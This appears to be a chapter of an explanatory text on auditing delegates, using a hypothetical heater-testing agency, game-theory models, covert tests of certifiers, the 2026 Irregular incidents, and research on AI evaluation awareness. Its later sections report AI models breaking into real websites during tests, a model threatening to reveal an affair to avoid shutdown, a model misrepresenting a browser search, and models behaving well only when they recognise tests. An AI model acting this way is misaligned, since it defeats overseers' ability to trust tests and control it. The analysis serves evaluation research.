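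### Why the agency will want to stop

Suppose the agency re-audits one clearance in five for two years and finds nothing wrong. The firm may have behaved well only because of the re-audits, so the clean record is not enough reason for an official to conclude that the firm is honest and cancel them to save money. Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*. The inspector would rather not pay to check a party that complies, but that party complies only if it expects checks.

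Suppose a re-audit costs the agency 0.5 units and has a 50% chance of detecting a false clearance in time to prevent 10 units of harm. If the agency decides separately whether to re-audit each clearance, a re-audit is worth its cost only when the chance of a false clearance is at least 10%, because it then prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 units of harm. The firm refrains from falsifying clearances only if the agency re-audits at least 20% of them. In the only stable outcome, the agency re-audits 20% of clearances and the firm falsifies 10%, so the agency's expected loss is 1 unit per clearance.

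If the agency commits in advance to a re-audit rate slightly above 20%, the firm no longer gains by cheating, so the agency's only loss is the expense of the re-audits, about 0.1 per clearance. It does almost the same number of re-audits as it would without the commitment, but its loss is about nine-tenths smaller.

Without a commitment, harsher penalties don't reduce falsification. If the firm's loss doubles to 40, the agency needs only half as many re-audits to deter the firm, so it does half as many. The firm still falsifies 10% of clearances, because that rate depends on the agency's costs and not on the penalty.

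The agency could commit itself by writing the number of re-audits into the contract, paying the second laboratory for the year in advance and publishing how many it has done. It should announce the rate but not which heaters it will choose. If the firm knows which ones, it will know when to be strict, as Boeing's inspectors did. The agency can review the rate once a year if costs or stakes have changed, but it shouldn't lower the rate just because the re-audits found nothing.

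### Products the agency knows to be faulty

When dangerous heaters are rare, most re-audits repeat tests of safe ones. If one heater in 100 is dangerous, 50 randomly chosen re-audits have a 60% chance of including no dangerous heaters, in which case the agency would learn little about how the firm treats them.

In a covert test, the agency uses what looks like an ordinary manufacturer to submit a heater it knows is faulty. Because the agency already knows about the fault, it doesn't need a second laboratory to find it. If a careless firm misses 30% of faults, sending it five such heaters has an 83% chance of exposing at least one miss.

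To learn about the firm's motives, the agency must also tempt it. The supposed manufacturer might hint that it will have other work for a helpful tester. The offer should resemble those that real manufacturers make, because a firm that would refuse every realistic bribe might still accept an absurdly large one. The application must look normal, or an exploitative firm will recognise the test and behave well.

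GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test of Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-saving goods. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products for certification. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It had also accepted all four manufacturers as partners within two weeks, although they consisted of little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones.

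One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials later agreed that probably nobody had read its description, because the automated system flagged only unusual energy figures. Another was an air cleaner, which the manufacturer's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Jonathan Meyer, one of the investigators, told Graham in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that they had begun with ordinary products and submitted odder ones when those passed without real scrutiny.

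The investigators had designed the products to meet Energy Star's requirements on paper, so an official who believed the forms had little reason to reject most of the products. The test mainly showed that hardly anyone checked whether the forms were true. An official did question the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than its best rival, but then accepted an email repeating it.

Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent body, and this requirement stopped two of them. Energy Star rejected a fan because the trade body that should have tested it had no record of it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. For the air cleaner, officials relied on the applicant instead, asking the fake manufacturer whether it met the safety standard and accepting its answer. The fourth product, a string of lights, never received an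 answer.

The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, which ran the programme, agreed that it relied on manufacturers to certify themselves. They pointed out that they also tested some products already on sale and that companies reported rivals for false claims. GAO had not tested these checks, so its results don't show how long a real product with false figures would have kept its label. The agencies also thought the threat of prosecution deterred lying, although the warning on their forms cited the wrong part of the US Code.

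The Energy Star process that certified nonexistent products would also have approved a real product with invented figures. Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble* reports that an official told a newspaper the false certifications hadn't harmed consumers because the products didn't exist, but two of the fake manufacturers received enquiries from real companies that wanted to buy from them.

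The two agencies had already begun planning independent pre-certification tests. These tests were in place by 2011, and GAO found that some manufacturers were considering reducing their participation because of the cost. Adding checks to a voluntary scheme can drive away honest participants, much as strict screening drives away aligned candidates.

### The fake hip implant

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies assess high-risk medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, assesses them instead (Cohen, 2012, *Notified bodies*).

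The *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* tested Europe's system of medical device regulation with an invented hip replacement, modelled on a metal-on-metal hip that had been recalled worldwide on safety grounds. Undercover reporters presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the investigation concluded that some of the bodies were more interested in attracting business than in protecting patients.

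A certifier that offers a quotation hasn't yet certified anything, so this result isn't comparable with Energy Star's 15 approvals. The reporters learned most about how certifiers treat a potential customer, which is still useful because a manufacturer chooses its certifier partly based on such conversations.

A manufacturer that can approach many certifiers needs only one of them to approve its device. Suppose each of 14 certifiers has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous device, and their decisions are independent. A manufacturer that tries them all has a 77% chance of getting a certificate. Covertly testing one certifier at a time would miss this danger. A regulator can reduce it by assigning a certifier to each manufacturer, or by requiring certifiers to report every refusal to a register that the others must consult.

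### What a second reviewer adds

If the heater firm misses 30% of faults and a second laboratory independently misses 30%, only 9% of faults will get past both. But if they use the same model of gauge, they may miss the same faults, and the second test would then add almost nothing. The agency should choose a laboratory that uses different methods and should not tell it the firm's verdict, since a reviewer who knows the expected answer may stop looking after finding it.

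The second laboratory might also take a bribe. The firm would lose 20 if a re-audit exposed a false clearance, so it would pay the laboratory up to 20 to hide the result. If the agency raised the penalty to deter false clearances, the firm would be willing to pay a larger bribe.

Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal relies on a supervisor for evidence about an agent, and the agent can pay the supervisor to conceal it. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for revealing the evidence as the agent would pay for hiding it. In the heater example, the laboratory would receive 20 for each false clearance it exposed, and the agency could fund this from the firm's penalty. A smaller reward may be enough in practice, because secret payments are risky and the parties to them may not trust each other.

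The supervisor in Tirole's model can hide evidence but can't invent it. A real laboratory that earned 20 for every false clearance might damage a valve and blame the firm. The agency can guard against this by keeping a sealed heater from the same batch, which a third laboratory can test if the firm disputes the result.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, 1993) considers a company with two kinds of auditor. The internal auditor costs less than the external one but, unlike the external one, may collude with the manager. The owners can use the internal auditor routinely and send in the external one at random. For the heater agency, the internal auditor corresponds to a local laboratory that has re-audited the firm for years. The external auditor might be a foreign laboratory that occasionally repeats the local one's work.

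Occasional outside checks make the local laboratory's silence less valuable to the firm. If the foreign laboratory has a 50% chance of exposing a false clearance anyway, the firm will pay the local one at most 10 to hide it. A penalty of 20 for concealment would then be enough to make the local laboratory refuse.

Kofman and Lawarrée assume that the external auditor is honest. A real one could be corrupted too, especially if the agency used it so regularly that the firm got to know its staff. The Gujarat researchers had the same worry about their engineering colleges. The agency can covertly test its re-auditors by sending them a heater it knows is faulty, along with the firm's supposed clearance, instead of adding more layers of auditors.

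### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

Another way to check a decision is to have two investigators argue opposite sides. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in *Advocates* (1999) that partisans can be easier to motivate than one neutral expert.

Suppose the agency is considering whether to change the pressure limit for old heaters. Some evidence might favour a lower limit and some a higher one. Searching for either kind costs an investigator 1 and has a 40% chance of success. The agency will change the limit if it sees evidence on only one side. If it sees evidence on both sides or neither, it will keep the present limit. It can't observe how hard anyone searched, and it can base pay only on its decision.

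A neutral investigator who reports no reason for change may have found strong evidence on both sides or may not have looked at all. The agency therefore pays the investigator only if the limit changes. Searching one side gives the investigator a 40% chance of payment, and searching both raises this to only 48%, because evidence on the second side may cancel what the investigator found on the first. The payment has to be 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile, so the agency pays 6 on average.

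Now suppose the agency hires one advocate for a lower limit and another for a higher one, and pays each only if its side wins. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of winning, because it wins only if it finds evidence and the other doesn't. A payment of about 4.2 for winning is enough to make each of them search. The agency expects to pay about 2 in total, which just covers the cost of the searches, and gets the same evidence for a third of the price.

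This advantage depends on the agency being unable to reward evidence directly. If it could verify evidence on both sides and pay for each piece, a neutral investigator would have no reason to avoid the second search. Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their case. Their opponents have a reason to look for it, but they need money and access to find it, so a small consumer group would be at a disadvantage against a rich manufacturer.

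The manufacturer already argues that its heater is safe, so the agency may only need to hire someone to argue that it isn't. It could pay a laboratory for each fault it finds that a third party confirms, as some AI companies reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The agency may not be able to interpret pressure readings, but it can tell whether the manufacturer has an answer when the laboratory brings in a stuck valve.

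### Telling carelessness from exploitation

One wrong clearance rarely shows whether the firm was careless or exploitative, but a series of errors can.

A careless firm with faulty gauges would sometimes block sound heaters as well as clear dangerous ones. Suppose re-audits find 12 errors, and in 11 of them the firm cleared a dangerous heater. If the firm were equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of at least 11 such errors would be only about 0.3%. The agency can make this comparison only if it re-audits some of the heaters the firm blocked.

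But lenient errors don't prove exploitation, because careless testing also causes them. A firm that tests one valve instead of ten will miss faults but rarely report ones that don't exist. The agency should therefore look at who benefited. Suppose one manufacturer makes 20% of the heaters the firm clears and also gives the firm consulting work. If six of ten false clearances went to that manufacturer, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because random errors would give it six or more only about 0.6% of the time.

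The agency should decide which manufacturers to examine before it sees the errors. If it instead looked for a similar cluster at any of five equally large manufacturers, it would find one by chance about 3% of the time. If it also searched for many other kinds of pattern, it would eventually find one in an honest firm's work.

The four kinds of bad delegate tend to leave different patterns:

| Kind of firm | Direction of errors | Where they occur | Underlying readings |
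|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | Often both ways | Anywhere, especially in unfamiliar designs | Complete but wrong |
| Partly divergent | Mostly missed faults | Where proper tests are slow or expensive | Too few |
| Captured | Lenient | Among manufacturers it knows well | Complete, with faults explained away |
| Exploitative | Lenient | Where someone rewards it | Altered, invented or missing |

Capture and exploitation are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the firm favours particular manufacturers. A covert test, in which a stranger submits a faulty heater and hints at a reward, can help. A captured firm has no attachment to the stranger, so it will probably block the heater, but an exploitative firm may accept the offer.

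An exploitative firm that knows how the agency analyses errors can disguise its own errors. It might wrongly block five obsolete heaters to offset wrongly clearing five best-selling ones. The agency should therefore compare the value of the errors as well as their number.

### What happened at Irregular

The break-ins during Irregular's 2026 hacking tests involved models from four competing developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Each party gave its own account of who was responsible.

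Meta attributed its case to a misconfiguration by its contractor, Irregular, that had inadvertently given its model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's own containment and monitoring were adequate, and how the company authorised tests with reduced safety guardrails. A developer that lets a contractor run its model could still monitor what the model does.

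Google said that its Gemini model had entered three websites it mistook for part of the test, and that it stopped in all three cases. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, as saying that Google had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with its partner, Irregular, on changes to the testing process. She added that the events showed why it is important to train models to act responsibly. She attributed the faulty procedure to Irregular but treated the model's conduct as a matter for developers.

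OpenAI also pointed to a misconfigured environment at Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic accepts part of the responsibility by referring to a misunderstanding with its partner.

Irregular accepted that it had made mistakes, including inventing a company name for a scenario without noticing that it matched a real web address. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations. If its clients set those deadlines, they share some responsibility for the haste.

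The pattern fits carelessness much better than exploitation. The same faulty scenario affected four rival clients, and nothing in the accounts suggests that Irregular profited from the break-ins. But it may have gained by working quickly, so a firm whose goals partly diverged from its clients' because it valued speed too highly could have made the same mistakes.

A client found the problem by re-examining old work after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. Anthropic found three cases, which involved only six of its 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. If Anthropic had re-examined a random 1% of the runs, it would have had only a 6% chance of catching any of the six. Even a random 20% would have missed them all about a quarter of the time.

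The one-in-five rule would therefore have been a poor guide here. Random re-audits deter a firm from lying because it fears being selected, but they can't deter mistakes the firm hasn't noticed. Rare and dangerous mistakes call for an automatic search of every record, followed by human inspection of suspicious cases. Irregular warns that this is difficult in its field, because a model taking a hacking test behaves suspiciously even when nothing has gone wrong.

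Irregular says it told the affected developers about the incidents in late July, but they disclosed them separately over seven weeks, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. She argues that the timing affected how people understood the events. Separate disclosures could make one misconfigured test look like four companies losing control of four models, and so like evidence of how capable the models are rather than of a problem with a supplier.

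Google was the last to disclose its incidents. It had initially decided not to because they had caused no damage, and it confirmed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google said it had told the three companies and federal authorities.

Irregular had published its own account in August, saying that it had waited for public comments "from all relevant customers". Google didn't comment publicly until September, so a reader of the August post could easily have concluded that no fourth developer was involved. Even if Irregular owed Google confidentiality, it could have left out the word "all".

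Security experts also criticised the post for giving no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that the post implied three different causes for the overlapping name. Irregular might have failed to follow its process, the overlap might have been impossible to foresee, or someone might have registered the address after Irregular designed the test. The remedy depends on the cause, and rechecking names before each test, as Irregular proposes, would directly address only the last. Woodward also noted that the post gave no dates for the promised improvements and named nobody responsible for them, and concluded that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

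Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave a more checkable account of an incident in its own tests that summer. The Record reports that AISI named the models, said how many incidents there had been and when it had detected them, and promised an independent review. It also paused its riskiest tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made the three changes it had promised to make before resuming those tests, including tighter internet controls and monitoring tests as they ran. AISI probably found it easier to be candid because, unlike Irregular, it had no commercial clients whose disclosures it might have had to wait for.

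SC Media recommends that testers record how they configured each evaluation, so that clients can learn later whether a newly discovered fault affected their results. The heater agency could require the firm to record which gauge it used for each test. If a gauge proved faulty, the agency could identify every clearance that depended on it. The contract should also require the firm to report such a fault to the agency within days, even if the firm discovered it while working for somebody else.

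## What a good track record proves

Two years of re-audits have found no false clearances by the heater firm, and it now asks the agency for more authority and fewer checks. Its record is better evidence than its promises, because the firm had to do the work to earn that record. How much better depends on what an exploitative firm would have done in the same two years.

### What twenty clean decisions show

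Suppose the agency again starts out 80% confident that the firm is aligned, then learns that the firm made 20 decisions properly. An aligned firm always decides properly. An exploitative firm that decides properly 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times) of getting all 20 right. By the same rule that applied to statements, the agency divides its starting odds of 4:1 by 0.36 and gets about 11:1, or 92% confidence. If an exploitative firm would decide properly only 70% of the time, its chance of a clean record would be less than 1 in 1,000, and the agency's confidence would rise to almost 100%.

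| How often an exploitative firm behaves well | Confidence after 20 clean decisions | Clean decisions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 95% | 92% | 31 |
| 99% | 83% | 156 |
| Always, so far | 80% | No number is enough |

These figures assume the agency discovers every false clearance. If it discovers only one in ten, a firm that cheats 30% of the time looks clean 97% of the time, and 20 clean decisions raise the agency's confidence to only 88%.

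Treating cheating as random also ignores an exploitative firm's ability to choose when to cheat. Suppose that of every 100 firms, 80 are aligned, ten are exploitative and impulsive, and ten are exploitative and patient. The impulsive firms behave well 70% of the time, while the patient ones behave perfectly until something worth cheating for comes along. Until then, twenty clean decisions would rule out nearly all the impulsive firms but none of the patient ones, so the agency could be 89% confident that a remaining firm is aligned. Its confidence would still be 89% after another thousand such decisions.

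### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled an adviser who can be patient in this way. A listener makes a series of decisions, some more important than others. Before each decision, the adviser, knowing the facts, either reports them truthfully or lies. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The listener doesn't know which, but finds out after each decision whether the advice was true. Friends tell the truth, and an enemy may also tell the truth to pass for a friend.

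Suppose an adviser who may be an enemy advises a listener on four decisions, with stakes of 1, 2, 5 and 20. An enemy gains the stake if the listener acts on a lie, but the listener then knows the adviser is an enemy and ignores it, so an enemy can gain from only one lie. If it lied about the third decision, it would gain 5 but lose the chance to gain 20 on the fourth. It therefore tells the truth three times and lies the fourth time. The three true answers leave the listener's confidence that the adviser is a friend at 80%, because a friend would have given the same answers.

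If the stakes started high and then fell, an enemy would lie immediately, since no later decision would be worth as much. A true answer to the first question would then prove that the adviser was a friend, but the listener would have to take its biggest risk when it knew least about the adviser. When the stakes are more even, an enemy may lie at any point, so each true answer raises the listener's confidence a little.

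Even a listener that understands all this may be right to follow the advice on the largest decision. If there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend, following the advice is worthwhile unless the harm from a lie would be more than four times the benefit of true advice. With a heater that might explode, the harm could easily be greater than that.

The model is also encouraging in one way, because the enemy gives good advice while it waits. Sobel thinks this justifies long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

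### What the firm would lose by cheating

Suppose the heater firm earns a profit of 1 on each decision. It values each future profit at 0.9 times the one before it, because it would rather have money now and because the contract might end for other reasons. Economists call this 0.9 the firm's *discount factor*. If the agency dismisses the firm, the firm loses future profits that it values at 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. It will cheat if a single decision offers more than 9 on top of its ordinary profit. If nobody offered the firm more than 5 on any of a thousand clean decisions, that record is no evidence of what it would do for 12.

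The figure of 9 holds only if the agency is certain to catch the firm. If the agency catches only one false clearance in five, the firm expects to lose 1.8 and will cheat whenever it would gain more than that.

The firm also has less to lose as its contract runs out. With five decisions left after the present one, it would lose about 3.7 if dismissed, and on the last decision it would lose nothing. An expiry date makes it easier for the agency to leave a bad arrangement, but it also makes the final months the most dangerous. The agency should re-audit more of the firm's work during those months, or give the firm a good chance of renewal that it would lose by cheating.

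### Honest mistakes as cover

An enemy in Sobel's model can lie only once because the listener can be sure it was a lie. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to advisers whose information is imperfect, such as company insiders and market gurus. If a guru recommends a share and its price falls, the guru may have lied or made an honest mistake. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

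The heater agency would have the same difficulty. Suppose an aligned firm wrongly clears 5% of heaters, an exploitative one wrongly clears 15%, and the agency eventually learns of every error. One error lowers the agency's confidence that a firm is aligned from 80% to 57%, and ten correct decisions then bring it back to 80%.

A firm that cheats less often is much harder to detect. If the exploitative firm wrongly clears only 7% of heaters, the agency would typically need about 370 decisions for its confidence to fall to 50%. If better gauges reduced honest errors to 1%, and the exploitative firm still added two percentage points of its own, about 105 decisions would be enough. The agency has a reason to pay for accuracy even if honest mistakes do little harm, because those mistakes make a dishonest firm harder to detect.

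### Raising the stakes gradually

An agency that can't learn much from small decisions could make them larger step by step. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who doubt each other. They choose the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Only one outcome satisfies a strong condition on how they may renegotiate their plan, and in it they start with small stakes.

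Starting small limits the damage while impatient cheats reveal themselves. Suppose an agency works with 80 aligned firms and 20 exploitative ones, and drops any firm that cheats. Eight of the exploitative firms would cheat for a bribe of 2, six more for a bribe of 5, and four more for a bribe of 15, while the last two would hold out for more. If every firm faces these bribes in turn, the agency's confidence that a remaining firm is aligned rises from 80% to 87%, then 93%, then 98%.

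A firm that expects a larger temptation next time has a reason to resist the present one. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a profit of 1 per decision, it will cheat for a gain of 9 if the temptation never grows. If the temptation grows by 5% with each decision, the firm will wait until it reaches about 16, and if it grows by 10%, until it reaches 90. If it grows by more than about 11%, the firm will wait for the largest decision. The agency therefore learns little about a patient firm by promoting it rapidly. It learns more by promoting the firm slowly, but going from 1 to 100 in steps of 10% takes 49 steps.

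Partners who can commit to a plan may learn about each other faster. In a related model, *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that the best arrangements still generally start small but separate good partners from bad ones quickly. They also let good partners cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first. This is a reason for the agency to write the steps into the contract instead of negotiating each one.

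Gradual steps fail when the largest decision is unlike all the earlier ones. Suppose the firm has resisted temptations worth up to 15, and the agency now asks it to approve a heating system for every hospital in the country. The manufacturer would pay 500 for a false clearance. The agency is 98% confident that the firm is aligned, but the remaining 2% is the chance that the firm has been holding out for a larger offer. If the firm has only tested household heaters, its record may also be weak evidence that it can competently assess a hospital system.

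The agency could create the missing steps by approving the system for one hospital at a time. If it can't divide the decision, it should also get a second firm's approval, however good the first firm's record is. A covert test is unlikely to replace the missing steps, because a fake manufacturer offering 500 for an ordinary heater would make the firm suspicious.

### When an honest firm shades its advice

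So far, aligned firms have always reported what they found. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that concern for reputation can lead an honest adviser to lie. One of its examples is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend the policy, even if she cares only about good decisions now and in the future.

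The heater firm could face the same pressure. Suppose half of all heaters are safe, and the firm's tests give the right answer 90% of the time. An aligned firm reports its result, while an exploitative one clears everything. The agency starts with 80% confidence and later learns whether the heater was safe:

| Firm's decision | Heater turns out to be | Agency's confidence in the firm |
|---|---|---|
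| Clears it | Safe | 78% |
| Clears it | Dangerous | 29% |
| Blocks it | Safe | 100% |
| Blocks it | Dangerous | 100% |

The firm loses a little credibility by correctly clearing a safe heater and gains a lot by wrongly blocking one. An aligned firm that wants the agency to listen to it on more important decisions may therefore block a heater that passed its tests. Once the agency expects this, it learns less from a block. Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about its reputation compared with the present decision, its advice carries no information.

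He identifies three effects of letting the principal judge an adviser by its past advice. Biased advisers become less biased (the discipline effect), the principal learns who is biased (the sorting effect), and honest advisers become less candid (the political correctness effect). Any of these can outweigh the others. The principal may even do better by promising not to hold past advice against the adviser, if it can keep that promise.

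AI evaluators could feel this pressure too. Critics already suspect METR of being too close to Anthropic, so a reassuring finding could damage METR's reputation even if it were correct. There is no sign that this has influenced its reports, but harshness alone doesn't show that an evaluator is honest.

The heater agency can reduce the pressure by re-auditing blocked heaters as well as cleared ones, and by counting a needless block as an error. It should also ask for the firm's readings, which would show that a heater had passed before the firm blocked it.

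### AI systems given safety work

A developer that uses an AI model for safety research is also delegating. The model might monitor other models or prepare their training data, and much of its track record comes from tests before release. If the model can tell those tests from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*, a clean record may prove no more than the true answers the enemy gives when little is at stake.

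Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that after training meant to stop models from *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals their developers don't share, the models more often mentioned that they were being tested. This makes good behaviour after such training harder to interpret. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites another rise, at Anthropic, where the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

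What a model mentions is an incomplete measure of its awareness, because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges, a model may be aware of a test without saying so. Li and colleagues therefore asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models.

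OpenAI's own tests were even easier to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests in every group of traditional tests, but only about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of its judgements.

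Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness, and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. At least some models therefore seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. Others that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may behave the same anyway.

For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested four models on work much like the safety research a developer might delegate. The models acted as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help. The three models checked could barely distinguish the simulation from real use on ordinary coding tasks, but they could pick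 out the sabotage tests, often because the work was more sensitive than the real tasks used for comparison.

This is the problem of the hospital heating system again. Models probably don't yet do the most dangerous tasks in real use, so a model given one has good reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues warn that their tests might miss a model that would sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

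Williams and colleagues tried to make tests more like ordinary use by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having a new model write the next reply. On three measures, signs of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. The method was also better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. In the categories where they could compare the two, the method got the direction of large changes right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts.

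However, the method underestimated one behaviour by a factor of 21, in which GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method can also miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Old conversations may also give a new model no chance to misuse powers that earlier models lacked.

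### Doubts about the tests

In an earlier paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, researchers at the same British institute compared tests for scheming to 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes learning sign language (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They argue that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerate their findings. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model.

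They also question the idea of evaluation awareness. A model can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations without necessarily recognizing when someone is testing it, just as a program can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without detecting where its own computer is. This objection also applies to the sorting results of Li and colleagues.

Some researchers defend extreme scenarios as a way to find out what models can do. In an Anthropic study, models threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had closed off the models' other options until the harmful one looked best, but that a model could still have accepted being replaced. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to critics grouping his work with weaker studies, since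 the institute had credited his work in its paper with a strong control condition.

A model may also misbehave to match what researchers seem to expect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that when models were told they were dealing with real users, they still said they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time. They said so more often when the text was written in the style of an AI researcher.

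These criticisms weaken the evidence that current models scheme, but they don't make a clean test record more reassuring. If a model treats a contrived scenario as fiction, its behaviour there, good or bad, is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

### Where the comparison with a human adviser fails

Sobel's enemy keeps the same goals throughout. Summerfield and colleagues argue that an AI model has no single identity and can take on many roles, like an actor who plays a gangster on stage without being one. If so, a model may not be consistently a friend or an enemy. It could be reliable under one set of instructions and harmful under another without having planned to deceive anyone.

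The calculation of what a firm would lose by cheating also doesn't apply to models. A model earns no fees, and nobody has shown that it values future work as a firm values future profits. So a developer can't assume that a model will stay honest for fear of losing the work, or that a model that misbehaves was waiting for a chance to gain more. Even without such a plan, a clean test record can mislead if the model behaves differently in tests for some other reason.

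Unlike the heater agency, developers can also examine a model's internal signals and put it through the same situation thousands of times. Suppose a harmful model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 30% of the rest. It would have only a 5% chance of passing all of a thousand tests. If it misbehaved only when it was certain that nobody was testing it, and was never wrong about this, a million tests wouldn't expose it.

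A firm with a reputation usually changes slowly, while developers replace their models every few months. The browser trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a developer could not have foreseen it from the records of earlier models. The developer should therefore treat each new model as a new candidate, even if it has the same name and does the same job as the last one.

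## Commitments that bind

The heater agency can't tell from a clean record what its testing firm would do for a bribe larger than any it has yet refused. The agency can reduce that doubt with a *credible commitment*, which is a promise that its maker would lose something by breaking or is unable to break. For example, the firm could deposit money that it forfeits if it gives a false clearance. If the firm's gauges send every reading straight to the agency's computers, the firm can't break a promise to disclose them all.

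### Hostages and bonds

Rulers once secured treaties by sending a son or daughter to live at the other side's court. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied this use of hostages to business. He argued that credible commitments mostly involve irreversible, specialised investments, which both partners make to protect the relationship.

Suppose the heater firm builds a test rig that suits only the agency's procedures. If the agency dismisses the firm, the rig becomes scrap, so the firm has more to lose by cheating. But once the rig is built, the agency could cut the firm's fee, knowing the firm can't use the rig elsewhere. So the firm will want something in return, such as a five-year contract or help paying for the rig.

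A *bond* does the same job with money. In the earlier example, the firm gains 2 from a false clearance and loses 20 if caught, and a re-audit detects half of false clearances, so the agency has to re-audit 20% of all clearances. If the firm also deposits a bond of 60, its loss rises to 80 and re-auditing 5% is enough. The agency must still commit to that 5%, or it will be tempted to rely on the bond and stop checking.

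The bond doesn't change what an aligned firm expects to lose through honest mistakes. If it wrongly clears 2% of heaters, it loses an average of 0.04 per clearance with or without the bond. But with the bond it pays a quarter as often and four times as much, and a small firm might not survive one payment. The bond also ties up money, which at 5% interest costs 3 a year for a bond of 60. The agency saves 0.075 per clearance by doing fewer re-audits, which cost 0.5 each, so the bond is worth its cost only if the firm handles more than 40 clearances a year.

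*Commitments by Hostage Posting* surveys research on deposits posted as hostages in games of trust. A hostage can make betrayal less attractive, compensate the victim, and signal what kind of partner is offering it.

The dice experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg illustrates how a deposit could work. Player B got $14 for not rolling a die, which left A with nothing, and $10 for rolling it, which left A with nothing only if B rolled a 1. Suppose B had first deposited $5, which would go to A whenever A ended up with nothing. A selfish B would then roll, because rolling would net about $9.17 on average and not rolling would net $9. B would also do better on average than the $5 each player got when A refused to trust B. The deposit works even though A can't tell whether B rolled, but a B who rolls a 1 loses $5 through bad luck.

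### Where bonds fail

Legal liability resembles a bond that the firm pays afterwards, if it still has the money. A firm with assets of 30 can lose only 30, however large the fine, so the agency would have to re-audit about 13% of its clearances instead of 5%. Collecting the bond in advance solves this problem, but it excludes aligned firms that can't raise the money.

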